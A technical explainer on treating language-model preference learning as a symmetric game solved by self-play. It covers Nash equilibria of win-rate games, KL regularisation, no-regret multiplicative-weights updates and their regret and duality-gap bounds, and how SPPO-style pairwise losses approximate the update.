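# Optimistic and no-regret self-play for learning policies from preferences

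## Preference learning as a game a model plays against itself

A language model's policy is the probability distribution from which it samples its response to a prompt. Preference learning adjusts this policy using comparisons, in which a person or another model picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. Since about 2023, some researchers have treated these comparisons as the payoffs of a two-player game in which both players are copies of the model being trained. They aim to find the game's equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. They usually look for it through self-play, in which the model competes with its own current or recent answers and shifts towards those that win. The update rules come from online learning theory. They include "no-regret" rules, which in the long run perform about as well per round as the best fixed policy in hindsight,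 and "optimistic" versions, which also use a prediction of the next payoff.

### Scores from comparisons

The usual way to train on comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers collect pairs of responses in which the better one is labelled. They then train a reward model, a second network that gives each response a single score, so that the preferred responses tend to score higher. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to move the policy towards high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative, trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs without a separate reward model, but it is still based on the assumption that the labels reflect a single underlying score for each response.

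That assumption is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It gives every response y a score R(y) and makes the chance of winning a comparison depend only on the difference in scores:

P(y ≻ y′) = σ(R(y) − R(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds for two of the comparisons among three responses determine the odds for the third. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024), the paper that brought the game formulation to language models, gives an example with scores of 0, log 9 and log 2. The second response beats the first at odds of 9 to 1 and the third beats the first at 2 to 1, so the second must beat the third at 9 to 2, a win rate of 9/11. The model also rules out cyclic preferences, since a chain of responses that each score higher than the next can't return to its start.

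Populations can easily violate this, even when each person is consistent. Suppose one third of people rank three responses 1, 2, 3, another third rank them 2, 3, 1, and the rest 3, 1, 2. Then two thirds prefer response 1 to 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1. This cycle is an example of Condorcet's paradox. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if there are no ties, a score that ranks y above y′ whenever a majority prefers y exists exactly when the preferences contain no such cycle. Their condition uses only the order of the scores, so replacing the Bradley-Terry formula with a more flexible one would not help.

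Liu and colleagues drew the population shares of the six possible rankings of three responses at random and found a cycle in about 6% of draws. They also proved that, for n responses, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast in n if a fixed panel of three or more labellers draw their rankings independently from a Luce model. In that model, each response has a positive weight, and a labeller fills first place, then second place and so on, choosing among the remaining responses with probability proportional to their weights. The result depends on the panel being fixed, because in an unlimited population of such labellers a response with weight λ would beat one with weight λ′ at the rate λ/(λ + λ′), which is the Bradley-Terry model again and has no cycles. The theorem is therefore good evidence that small panels produce cyclic majorities, but weaker evidence that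 the populations they are drawn from do.

The evidence from practice is also indirect. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites psychological experiments from 1954 and 1969 in which people's choices were intransitive. It also cites a comparison in which a model that reads both responses together predicted preferences better than a Bradley-Terry reward model trained from the same base model on the same data. That result favours pairwise models, but their advantage could come from something unrelated to cycles in preferences.

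### The game and its equilibrium

The game formulation uses only comparisons between responses, without a score. It assumes a preference oracle, which can be people, a trained preference model or a judge model. Given a prompt and two responses, y and y′, the oracle prefers y to y′ with probability P(y ≻ y′). These probabilities must satisfy P(y ≻ y′) + P(y′ ≻ y) = 1, so a response compared with itself has a win rate of 1/2. The win rates can otherwise follow any pattern, including cycles, and the literature calls such patterns general preferences.

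Two players now each choose a policy. The first player's payoff is the expected win rate

J(π₁, π₂) = the average of P(y₁ ≻ y₂) over y₁ drawn from π₁ and y₂ drawn from π₂,

with a further average over prompts. The formulas here treat one prompt at a time, since the policy can answer each prompt separately. The second player receives J(π₂, π₁) = 1 − J(π₁, π₂). The payoffs always sum to 1, which makes the game constant-sum, and the two players face the same choices and the same rules, which makes it symmetric. Any policy scores exactly 1/2 against itself.

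A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player gains by switching alone. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that one exists for a finite set of responses, and by symmetry both players can use the same policy, called the Nash policy, π⋆. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) notes that this policy coincides with the maximal lottery, a voting rule already known in social choice theory that picks the winner by a suitably weighted random draw.

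The example used from here on has three responses, A, B and C. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.8. The last column of the table gives each response's win rate r(y) against a policy that answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 respectively.

| Response | against A | against B | against C | r(y) against π = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.53 |
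| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.41 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.56 |

For A the sum is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.53. Judges with consistent rankings could not produce a cycle this strong on their own. Any single ranking agrees with at most two of the three relations, so if every judge ranked consistently, the three win rates would sum to at most 2. Here they sum to 2.4, so at least 40% of the judgements must come from judges whose own preferences are cyclic.

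A Bradley-Terry reward model cannot fit this example exactly, because it requires the odds around a cycle to multiply to 1, and here they multiply to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. If the training pairs cover the three responses evenly, the best fit gives all three the same score and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair. If the pairs come from the policy (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the best fit gives A, B and C scores of about 0.49, 0 and 0.61. Munos and colleagues make the general point that the scores depend on which policy produced the data, whereas a pairwise model with enough data and capacity learns the same win rates regardless of the policy.

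The duality gap measures how far a policy is from equilibrium:

DualGap(π) = max over π₁ of J(π₁, π) − min over π₂ of J(π, π₂).

The first term is the best score any opponent can achieve against π, and the second is the worst score π can suffer. In a symmetric game these are two views of one quantity. Since J(π, π₂) = 1 − J(π₂, π), the second term equals 1 minus the first, and the gap is twice the best opponent's score minus 1. The best opponent is also easy to find. An opponent's score against π is the average of r(y) over the opponent's own responses, and an average cannot exceed its largest entry, so always giving the response with the highest r(y) is as good as anything. Hence

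DualGap(π) = 2 · max r(y) − 1.

The best reply to the policy in the table is C, and the gap is 2 × 0.56 − 1 = 0.12. Against the uniform policy, every response has a win rate of (0.5 + 0.8 + 0.2)/3 = 0.5, so the gap is zero and the uniform policy is a Nash policy. In this example it is the only one.

Always answering C, the best reply to (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), would beat that policy but raise the gap from 0.12 to 0.6, because B beats C with probability 0.8. Training against a fixed opponent generally has the same weakness. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) criticises IPO, an earlier method that optimises the win rate against a policy chosen in advance, for offering no protection against stronger rivals. In self-play, the opponent changes along with the model.

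### What the Nash policy promises

The only guarantee is that J(π⋆, π) ≥ 1/2 for every rival π. If it were lower for some rival, that rival would score above 1/2 against π⋆, and the second player would gain by switching to it. Cai and colleagues call this non-domination and distinguish it from maximising some unobserved utility. A win rate measures how many judgements go one way, not how strongly people feel, so a response that 51% of people slightly prefer beats one that 49% badly need.

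Distortion is the usual measure of how much utility a policy loses when it is learned only from comparisons. It is the worst-case ratio of the average utility of the best possible policy, chosen with full knowledge of everyone's utilities, to the average utility of the learned policy. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) shows that no rule has lower distortion than the Nash policy, apart from lower-order terms, when individual choices follow Bradley-Terry and are anonymous. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that this guarantee covers the population as a whole but does not extend to subgroups of users, so a particular group may do much worse than the average suggests.

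Whether the Nash policy reflects a diversity of opinion is more contested. Munos and colleagues argue that it can do so better than a reward maximiser, using an example with three types of people. Type 1 prefers y₂ to y₁, type 2 prefers y₁ to y₃, type 3 prefers y₃ to y₂, and each type is indifferent about the remaining pairs. Type 1 makes up 1/3 − ε of the population and the other two make up 1/3 + ε/2 each. For small positive ε, the reward model scores y₁ slightly above the rest, so a policy that only maximises reward always answers y₁. The Nash policy gives y₁ and y₂ a probability of 1/3 + ε/2 each and y₃ a probability of 1/3 − ε. When ε falls just below zero, the reward maximiser switches from y₁ to y₂, while the Nash policy barely changes.

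In the example, the equilibrium policy spreads its answers across the responses, while the reward maximiser always gives the same one. But the spread does not follow the number of supporters. In a three-way cycle, the equilibrium weight of a response is proportional to the margin between the other two. When ε = 0.02, type 3 makes up 34.3% of the population and favours y₃, yet y₃ gets only 31.3% of the answers. Type 1 makes up 31.3% and favours y₂, which gets 34.3%. The weights are set so that no opponent can exploit them, and they are close to the population shares here only because all the shares are near one third.

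When there is no cycle among the top responses, the Nash policy puts all its probability on one response. Suppose one response, which social choice theory calls a Condorcet winner, beats each of the others more than half the time. Against an opponent that always gives this response, a policy scores 1/2 when it gives the same response and less than 1/2 when it gives another. Any policy that sometimes gives another response therefore scores below 1/2 on average and cannot be an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues proved that, without ties, the Nash policy consists of a single response only when there is a Condorcet winner. Every Bradley-Terry population with a unique top score has one, and there the Nash policy and the unpenalised reward maximiser both always give the top-scoring response.

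If there are two possible responses and 51% of labellers prefer y₁ to y₂, the Nash policy always answers y₁, and the other 49% never see the answer they prefer. The preference-matching policy, from earlier work, instead makes π(y) proportional to e^(R(y)), so it answers y₁ 51% of the time and y₂ 49%. In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked whether a different payoff, computed from the same pairwise preferences, would make this kind of policy the equilibrium.

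No payoff that meets certain conditions, considered necessary for learning it in practice, has the target as its unique equilibrium for every target that gives all responses positive probability. The payoff for response i against response j must be a smooth function of the ratio of their target probabilities, and a response against itself must always earn the same constant. Neither the function nor the constant may depend on the target or on the number of possible responses n. The ratio condition is natural because, under Bradley-Terry, the win rate between two responses determines this ratio. The proof uses the fact that a unique equilibrium of this kind must leave the opponent indifferent among all responses. The opponent must remain indifferent when a little probability shifts between two responses in the target, which imposes conditions that the function cannot meet for every target.

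Shi and colleagues show that a payoff can avoid the theorem's limit if it depends on n. Their example is minus the ratio of the opponent's target probability to one's own, with n added when the two responses are the same. This is impractical for a language model because n is the number of possible texts, which is enormous and unknown. Preference matching is easier with reward-based training. Maximising a Bradley-Terry reward with a KL penalty of strength 1 towards a uniform reference gives exactly the preference-matching policy, and Shi and colleagues cite a modified form of RLHF that achieves the match by design.

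The two papers mostly describe different cases. Munos and colleagues are right that the equilibrium mixes where majorities are cyclic, and Liu and colleagues add that, without ties, the mixture then contains at least three responses. They think this is the usual case, because for their fixed panels the probability that a Condorcet winner exists falls towards zero as the number of responses, n, grows, at a rate of roughly 1/√n with three labellers. The earlier reservation about small panels applies here. The Nash policy is an unreliable way to represent minority opinion, since even a mixed equilibrium can leave out a popular response. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, four responses form a cycle, and the equilibrium gives three of them a probability of 1/3 each and the fourth zero, although the fourth beats one of those three with a win rate of 2/3.

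The better argument for the game formulation is that it follows the majority preference where a reward model may not. Liu and colleagues describe five labellers, two of whom rank the responses y₁, y₂, y₃ and three of whom rank them y₃, y₁, y₂. There is no cycle, and y₃ beats both others by three votes to two, so the Nash policy picks y₃. The reward maximiser picks y₁, whose fitted reward is highest because all five labellers prefer it to y₂. One might still prefer y₁, which nobody ranks last, and voting theorists have long disputed which of the two should win.

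### Staying near a reference model

In practice the game nearly always includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model before preference training. Munos and colleagues give two reasons: a preference model is more accurate on responses like those it learned from, and developers may want to stay close to a policy they already know to be safe. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

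KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts weight on responses that π_ref rarely gives. It is infinite if π gives a response that π_ref never gives. The divergence of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) from the uniform policy, for instance, is about 0.069. With β > 0 as the strength of the penalty, the KL-regularised game has the payoff

J_β(π₁, π₂) = J(π₁, π₂) − β KL(π₁ ‖ π_ref) + β KL(π₂ ‖ π_ref).

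Each player pays for its own distance and gains from the opponent's, so the game is still symmetric and constant-sum. Munos and colleagues proved that it has exactly one equilibrium, which the original game need not have. That equilibrium satisfies

π_β(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β),

where r(y) is the win rate of y against π_β itself.

The regularised equilibrium generally differs from the original Nash policy, as the running example shows. Against the uniform policy, all three responses have the same win rate, so the exponential factors are equal and the formula returns π_ref. The uniform policy therefore solves the regularised game only if the reference is uniform. How far the equilibrium moves depends on β and the reference. A later section covers methods that recover the original equilibrium.

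The penalty also softens the collapse onto a single response. With two responses, a uniform reference and a win rate of p for the first, the formula reduces to log(π_β(y₁)/π_β(y₂)) = (p − 1/2)/β. At p = 0.51 and β = 0.01, the model answers y₁ about 73% of the time; without the penalty, it would always answer y₁. Setting β = 0.25 brings the rate almost exactly to the 51% that preference matching requires, but at p = 0.9 the same β gives 83% instead of 90%. The theorem of Shi and colleagues concerns games without a penalty, but even with one, no single β matches the preferences of every population in this simple case.

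The promise changes as well. Equilibrium in the regularised game means J_β(π_β, π) ≥ 1/2, or, written out,

J(π_β, π) ≥ 1/2 + β KL(π_β ‖ π_ref) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

A rival no further from the reference than π_β still wins at most half the time, but one that has moved further may win more often. The distortion guarantee carries over with the same restriction. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* compares the equilibrium with the best policy that diverges no further from the reference than the equilibrium does. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, compute the duality gap with J_β in place of J, so it reaches zero at π_β, where the gap of the original game may still be positive.

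## How low regret in self-play leads to an equilibrium

We can know a policy's duality gap without knowing how to reduce it. In each round of self-play, the learner finds out only how well responses do against its current policy. Let π_t be the policy in round t and r_t(y) the win rate of response y against it. A training rule uses the win rates seen so far to produce the next policy, π_{t+1}. Researchers in online learning judge such rules by their regret, and in self-play low regret is enough to reach an equilibrium on average.

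### Regret and the trouble with best responses

Write ⟨r_t, π⟩ for the average of r_t(y) over responses y drawn from π. The regret after T rounds is

Reg_T = max over π of Σ_t (⟨r_t, π⟩ − ⟨r_t, π_t⟩), summed over t = 1, …, T.

The regret Reg_T compares the learner's total payoff with that of the best single policy, chosen in hindsight and played in all T rounds. The definition applies to any sequence of payoffs and any opponent. A rule is no-regret if Reg_T/T goes to zero for every sequence of payoffs between 0 and 1. It has linear regret if, on some sequence, its regret grows in proportion to T. In self-play, the learner's payoff ⟨r_t, π_t⟩ is always 1/2 because a policy wins against itself half the time, so the regret is the best fixed response's win rate summed over the T rounds, minus T/2.

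The most obvious rule is to switch each time to the best response to the current policy. In the running example, the policy goes from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to always answering C, then always B, then always A, and repeats this cycle forever. Its gap stays at 0.6 throughout the cycle.

The regret stays small here only because the example is symmetric. The cycle visits A, B and C equally often, and the equilibrium is also uniform. Suppose instead that A beats B with probability 0.95 and the other two win rates stay at 0.8. The best responses follow the same cycle, but always answering A would now win (0.5 + 0.95 + 0.2)/3 = 55% of comparisons against that cycle. The learner wins 50%, so its regret keeps growing by 0.05 per round. The average of its policies is still uniform, but the equilibrium is now (2/7, 2/7, 3/7).

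An opponent who knows the rule can hurt the learner more, even with the original win rates. After the opponent plays C, the learner will play B next, so the opponent switches to A. The learner then plays C, the opponent plays B, and so on. The learner has only a 20% chance of winning each round, while any fixed response would have won half the time on average, so the regret is about 0.3T. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) rejects the greedy rule because of this kind of instability, in which the next policy can be very far from the current one.

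### Taking smaller steps

Online mirror descent (OMD) adds a penalty for moving away from the current policy:

π_{t+1} = the policy π that maximises η⟨r_t, π⟩ − KL(π ‖ π_t).

The step size η > 0 sets how much the latest win rates count against the penalty. To solve this, let Z_t = Σ π_t(y) · e^(η r_t(y)), summed over all responses, and define a policy q by q(y) = π_t(y) · e^(η r_t(y)) / Z_t. Taking logarithms gives η r_t(y) = log(q(y)/π_t(y)) + log Z_t. Averaging both sides over π and subtracting KL(π ‖ π_t) then gives

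η⟨r_t, π⟩ − KL(π ‖ π_t) = log Z_t − KL(π ‖ q).

The left side is the quantity to maximise. On the right, log Z_t does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = q. The maximiser is therefore q, and the update is

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η r_t(y)).

With KL as the distance, OMD is multiplicative weights, also called Hedge. Other distances give other algorithms, such as gradient ascent for squared Euclidean distance. In the KL update, only differences in win rate matter, because adding the same constant to every r_t(y) multiplies each response's weight and Z_t by the same factor, which cancels. A response that starts with zero probability stays at zero, however often it would win.

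In the running example with η = 0.5, the three probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 grow by factors of e^0.265, e^0.205 and e^0.28. Dividing by their new total, Z_t ≈ 1.285, gives a policy of about (0.507, 0.287, 0.206). B had the lowest win rate, so it loses a little weight to A and C.

*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) starts from this update. A language model can't carry it out directly, because Z_t is a sum over every possible text. The paper's method (SPPO), the INPO method of Zhang and colleagues, and Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) each train the model to approximate the update, using losses derived in the next section.

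The calculation that produced the update also gives its regret. Since q is π_{t+1}, rearranging the identity above yields, for every fixed policy π,

KL(π ‖ π_{t+1}) = KL(π ‖ π_t) − η⟨r_t, π⟩ + log Z_t.

Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for averages of exponentials, says that log Z_t ≤ η⟨r_t, π_t⟩ + η²/8 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Substituting this gives

η(⟨r_t, π⟩ − ⟨r_t, π_t⟩) ≤ KL(π ‖ π_t) − KL(π ‖ π_{t+1}) + η²/8.

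So whenever π would have done clearly better than the learner, the update moves the learner closer to π. That can't go on forever, because the distance to π was finite at the start and can't fall below zero. When one adds up all T rounds, the KL terms cancel except for the first and last. With D as the largest KL distance of any policy from the starting policy π_1, what remains is

Reg_T ≤ D/η + ηT/8.

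Increasing η raises the second term and lowers the first. The best choice, η = √(8D/T), gives Reg_T ≤ √(DT/2). This bound grows more slowly than T, so the rule is no-regret, and it holds however the opponent behaves.

### From regret to the duality gap

The link to the equilibrium takes only a few lines. In self-play the opponent in round t is π_t, so ⟨r_t, π⟩ = J(π, π_t), the win rate of π against π_t. The learner's own payoff is 1/2. Hence

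Reg_T/T = max over π of (1/T) Σ J(π, π_t) − 1/2.

Now let π̄ be the average policy, with π̄(y) = (1/T) Σ π_t(y). A win rate is an average over the opponent's responses, so the average win rate of π against π_1, …, π_T equals its win rate against π̄:

(1/T) Σ J(π, π_t) = J(π, π̄).

The best opponent of π̄ therefore wins with probability 1/2 + Reg_T/T. Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives the duality gap:

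DualGap(π̄) = 2 · Reg_T/T.

With the exact regret this is an equality, and any upper bound on the regret gives an upper bound on the gap. We can check this with the first two policies of the example. C has a win rate of 0.560 against the first and 0.566 against the second, a total of 1.126, while the learner's win rate is 1/2 in each round, a total of 1. The regret is therefore 1.126 − 1 = 0.126, and the gap of the averaged policy is 2 × 0.126/2 = 0.126.

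Combining this with the regret bound gives DualGap(π̄) ≤ √(2D/T). Halving this bound takes four times as many rounds. The step size also has to shrink like 1/√T, since with a constant η the bound never falls below η/4.

The number of rounds needed depends on D. If any policy is allowed, the one furthest from π_1 always gives the response that is least likely under π_1, so D is the largest value of −log π_1(y). In the running example that is log 5 ≈ 1.6, and about 320 rounds guarantee a gap of 0.1. A language model needs far more rounds. Suppose a response has 200 tokens (the word pieces in which a model writes), and the starting model gives each a probability of 1/2. Then −log π_1(y) is about 139 for that response, and the same guarantee would need roughly 28,000 rounds. Many texts are far less likely than this one, which makes D even larger.

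The bound is kinder to rivals that resemble the starting model. For one particular rival π, the proof only uses KL(π ‖ π_1), and it gives

J(π, π̄) ≤ 1/2 + KL(π ‖ π_1)/(ηT) + η/8.

After a modest number of rounds, π̄ may be safe from policies near the starting model and still lose to distant ones.

These ideas are much older than language models. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, studied a player who repeatedly plays a game with n options without knowing the payoff table. After each round the player learns what every option would have lost, and multiplies each option's weight by b raised to the power of that loss, for some b between 0 and 1. With b = e^(−η), this is the update above. They showed that over T rounds the player's average loss exceeds that of the best fixed strategy by at most √(2 log n/T) + (log n)/T, and used this to give a short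 new proof of von Neumann's minimax theorem. In that proof the opponent always makes the most damaging reply, and the averages of both players' strategies approximately solve the game. They intended the method for games whose tables are unknown or too large for linear programming, which is certainly true of a table with a row and a column for every possible text.

Their later paper, *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999), uses the KL divergence to analyse the rule. Wu and colleagues adapt a theorem from that paper to prove that the averaged policy converges at the same 1/√T rate.

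Zhang and colleagues extended the result to the KL-regularised game. The KL penalty makes the payoff nonlinear in the learner's policy, so OMD uses the payoff's gradient at the current policy, which is r_t(y) − β log(π_t(y)/π_ref(y)) up to a constant. Because the payoff is concave in the learner's policy, regret computed from these gradients is at least as large as the true regret. Regret also still gives an upper bound on the gap. The win rates are linear, so they don't need concavity for this step, and the KL penalty of the averaged policy is at most the average of the individual policies' penalties.

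The slopes are large wherever the policy and the reference assign very different probabilities to a response. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume that |log(π(y)/π_ref(y))| ≤ B for every policy the algorithm can produce. Under this assumption, the gap of the averaged policy is at most of order max(βB, 1) · √(D/T). They do not derive a value for B, and B could be large for long responses because small differences in token probabilities add up over the text.

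### One player and a changing reward

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) turned this theory into a general method for preference learning, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO). SPO was developed independently of SPPO, despite the similar name. Earlier work on preference games mostly used "dueling", in which two separate no-regret learners play each other. With large models, this requires keeping two models in memory and dealing with the instability of adversarial training.

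Swamy and colleagues proved that a single learner is enough. If two players use the same deterministic rule and start from the same policy, they face identical opponents in the first round. Because the game is symmetric, each response earns the same payoff for either player. Both therefore make the same update and face identical opponents in the second round, and by induction in every later one. The second player always duplicates the first, so it is unnecessary. If the rule involves random choices, the same argument works when both players share them.

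For any no-regret rule, the averaged policy has a gap of at most 2 · Reg_T/T, as above. The argument assumes that the set of policies contains all mixtures of its members and that the learner sees exact win rates in every round.

In practice, r_t behaves like an ordinary reward. In each round, the learner holds its opponent fixed at π_t, treats a response's win rate against π_t as its reward, and takes a reinforcement learning step. The opponent then changes, which changes the reward function. Standard algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), widely used in RLHF, can therefore optimise the policy without modification.

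Much of the paper concerns tasks with many steps, such as controlling a robot. For these tasks, the theoretical version of SPO runs Hedge separately after every possible history of states and actions. With H steps and |A| possible actions per step, the averaged policy has a gap of at most 8H√(log|A|/T), where payoffs run from −1 to 1 and the largest possible gap is 2. If each token of a 200-token response were an action, with a vocabulary of 100,000, this bound would stay above the largest possible gap until about seven million rounds. For language models, Swamy and colleagues instead suggest treating a whole response as one action, which leads back to the exponential update. The bound √(2D/T) then drops below the largest possible gap after about 4,600 rounds, even if the starting policy is uniform over all such responses.

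Swamy and colleagues also showed that SPO can be faster when there is a clear winner. Suppose one policy beats all others by a margin of more than Δ, and no two of the others differ by more than Δ. The probability of the losing policies then shrinks exponentially, so the learner soon adds almost no regret and the gap of the average policy falls roughly as 1/T instead of 1/√T. They describe this as the case in which a reward function explains the preferences, but the condition is stricter than that. It fails, for example, if the best response barely beats the second best while both easily beat a third. The bound is also proportional to the number of policies, so it is of little use for language models. A later section covers faster rates that need no clear winner.

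The practical version departs from the theorem. It samples a trajectory (one complete attempt at the task), computes its win rate against a queue of 10 to 100 recent trajectories, and spreads that reward evenly over the steps. Spreading the reward doesn't change which policies are best, because the total stays the same. But the queue also holds attempts by slightly older policies, so the opponent is no longer exactly π_t. The algorithm also returns the single policy that does best on validation data, while the theorem covers only the average policy. The queue doesn't work for language models, because responses to different prompts aren't comparable, so the model has to write several responses to each prompt instead.

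Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on small choice problems and simulated control tasks, but not on language models. Their baseline was a reward model that learned from new comparisons throughout training. In one test, three groups of judges each ranked three options consistently, but their combined preferences formed a cycle. SPO came very close to the equilibrium for a range of group sizes, while the baseline usually ended up choosing the same option every time.

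On control tasks where the preferences came from a true reward, SPO matched or beat the baseline. With some of the preference labels flipped at random, SPO did about as well in some environments and noticeably worse in others. This makes sense because a reward model averages out noise over many comparisons and SPO does not.

### Why the last policy cannot replace the average

Another of their experiments shows that the individual policies can keep changing even when their average over training looks like the equilibrium. A simulated four-legged robot walked on a plane, and the preference between two attempts depended on where they ended. An attempt lost to any that ended in the next 45-degree slice around the centre, and within the same slice, the one further out won. The equilibrium spreads its end points evenly over all directions. During training, the robot's end point instead swept round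 the centre in full circles.

For multiplicative weights, the identity behind the regret bound explains this. Suppose the game has a Nash policy π⋆ with full support, meaning that it gives every response some probability. No response can win more than half the time against π⋆, yet π⋆ scores exactly 1/2 against itself. So every response that π⋆ uses must win exactly half the time against it, and here that is all of them. It follows that π⋆ wins exactly half the time against any policy, including π_t, so ⟨r_t, π⋆⟩ = 1/2. With π = π⋆, the identity becomes

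KL(π⋆ ‖ π_{t+1}) = KL(π⋆ ‖ π_t) + log Z_t − η/2.

Jensen's inequality says that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Z_t is the average of e^(η r_t(y)) over π_t, so log Z_t ≥ η⟨r_t, π_t⟩ = η/2. Therefore

KL(π⋆ ‖ π_{t+1}) ≥ KL(π⋆ ‖ π_t).

If the current policy gives every response some probability, the two sides are equal only when all responses have the same win rate against it, in which case the policy is already an equilibrium. From any other such policy, each update strictly increases the KL distance to the equilibrium, by at most η²/8.

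The step computed earlier, from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to about (0.507, 0.287, 0.206), is an example. The KL distance from the uniform equilibrium rises from 0.0702 to 0.0707. The best opponent is still C, whose win rate rises from 0.560 to 0.566, so the gap rises from 0.120 to about 0.132.

The gap doesn't have to rise in every round. *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (2026) bounds the gap by a constant times the square root of the KL distance from a full-support equilibrium. A policy close to equilibrium therefore has a small gap, but as the policy moves away, the gap may rise or fall depending on the direction.

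In the running example, the policy mostly circles. Under a linear approximation of the update near the uniform policy, a full lap takes about 73 rounds at η = 0.5, and the KL distance grows by about 72% over that lap. At η = 0.05, a lap takes ten times as long and the distance grows by about 6%. Smaller steps make the spiral tighter, but it still leads outwards. Averaging works because policies on opposite sides of the circle nearly cancel out, so it achieves little before the first lap is complete.

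*Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2018) showed this movement away from equilibrium for two players in general zero-sum games. *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* (Cheung) proved that with any constant step size and a full-support equilibrium, the policies approach the boundary of the space, where at least one option has probability zero. Real training uses sampled responses instead of exact win rates, but *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) finds the same tendency towards the boundary when players sample their moves.

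These results assume an equilibrium that uses every option, which is unrealistic for a language model because most possible texts are nonsense. If a single response beats all others, the last policy can do well. For example, with two responses and a win rate of 0.8 for the first, each update multiplies the odds of the first by e^(0.3η), and the policy converges to always giving it. The drift can still occur when the good responses form a cycle, because the updates push the probability of the bad responses toward zero and leave something close to a smaller game whose equilibrium uses every option. How much this matters for language models depends on how common such cycles are.

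Using the average policy π̄ instead is awkward, because sampling from it means picking one of the T past models at random and generating the entire response with that model. Averaging the models' weights or their next-token probabilities would give a different policy. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, consider the storage and computation needed to use π̄ prohibitive for language models.

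A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so storing the models from all 28,000 rounds of the earlier example would take about 440 terabytes. Generating one response from π̄ takes no more computation than generating it from a single model, although a server would need ready access to all the models. Computing the probability that π̄ gives to a response, which further training may require, means running every model.

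Storage is not a problem with only a few rounds, but the theorem's bound is then uninformative unless D is small. Zhang and colleagues train for three rounds, and at T = 3 the bound √(2D/T) is below 1, the largest possible gap, only if D is less than 1.5. One could also train a single new model to imitate the mixture, but this requires another training run and may introduce errors.

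## Turning the update into a loss on pairs of responses

Trainers cannot apply the multiplicative update π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) · e^(η r_t(y)) / Z_t directly to a language model, because they cannot compute the normaliser Z_t or r_t(y) exactly. r_t(y) is an average over everything the current model might write. Trainers can, however, sample responses, have a judge compare them, and compute each response's log-probability by adding up those of its tokens. SPPO, DNO, INPO and online IPO all build training losses from these comparisons and log-probabilities.

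### Removing the normaliser

Taking logarithms of the update gives log(π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y)) = η r_t(y) − log Z_t. The last term is the same for every response, so it cancels when one subtracts the equation for a second response y′:

log(π_{t+1}(y)/π_{t+1}(y′)) − log(π_t(y)/π_t(y′)) = η(r_t(y) − r_t(y′)).

In the running example with η = 0.5, the log-odds of C against B must rise by 0.5 × (0.56 − 0.41) = 0.075. A policy that satisfies the equation for every pair must be π_{t+1}, because the equations fix all the ratios between its probabilities and the probabilities sum to 1.

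The win rates still have to be estimated. A judge can compare y with n fresh responses from π_t and count the wins. By Hoeffding's inequality, the estimate is off by more than 0.1 with probability at most 2e^(−0.02n), which falls to 5% at n = 185. The normal approximation, which is less conservative, gives about 100 comparisons. An error of 0.1 is still large, because the win rates in the example differ by only 0.03 to 0.15, and reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many comparisons. Using a judge model that outputs a probability instead of a verdict removes some of the noise, but y must still be compared with a sample of responses.

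### Fitting the win rates: SPPO and DNO

SPPO keeps the normaliser but replaces it with a constant. Wu and colleagues sample K responses to each prompt, estimate each one's win rate r̂_t(y) by averaging the judge's win probabilities against all K, and minimise

the average over y drawn from π_t of (log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − η(r̂_t(y) − 1/2))².

Here η/2 replaces log Z_t. By the inequalities from the regret analysis, log Z_t lies between η/2 and η/2 + η²/8, so the error is negligible when η is small. Wu and colleagues justify the constant differently. They suppose that the probability of one response beating another is either 0 or 1, with equal chance. Each response then wins about half its comparisons against a large sample, and Z_t approaches e^(η/2). But this assumption also gives every response about the same win rate, which leaves nothing to learn.

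Their 1/√T guarantee for the averaged policy applies to the loss with the true win rates and the true Z_t. It assumes that the model can represent each update exactly and that training finds it. The guarantee does not cover the sampled win rates or the constant η/2.

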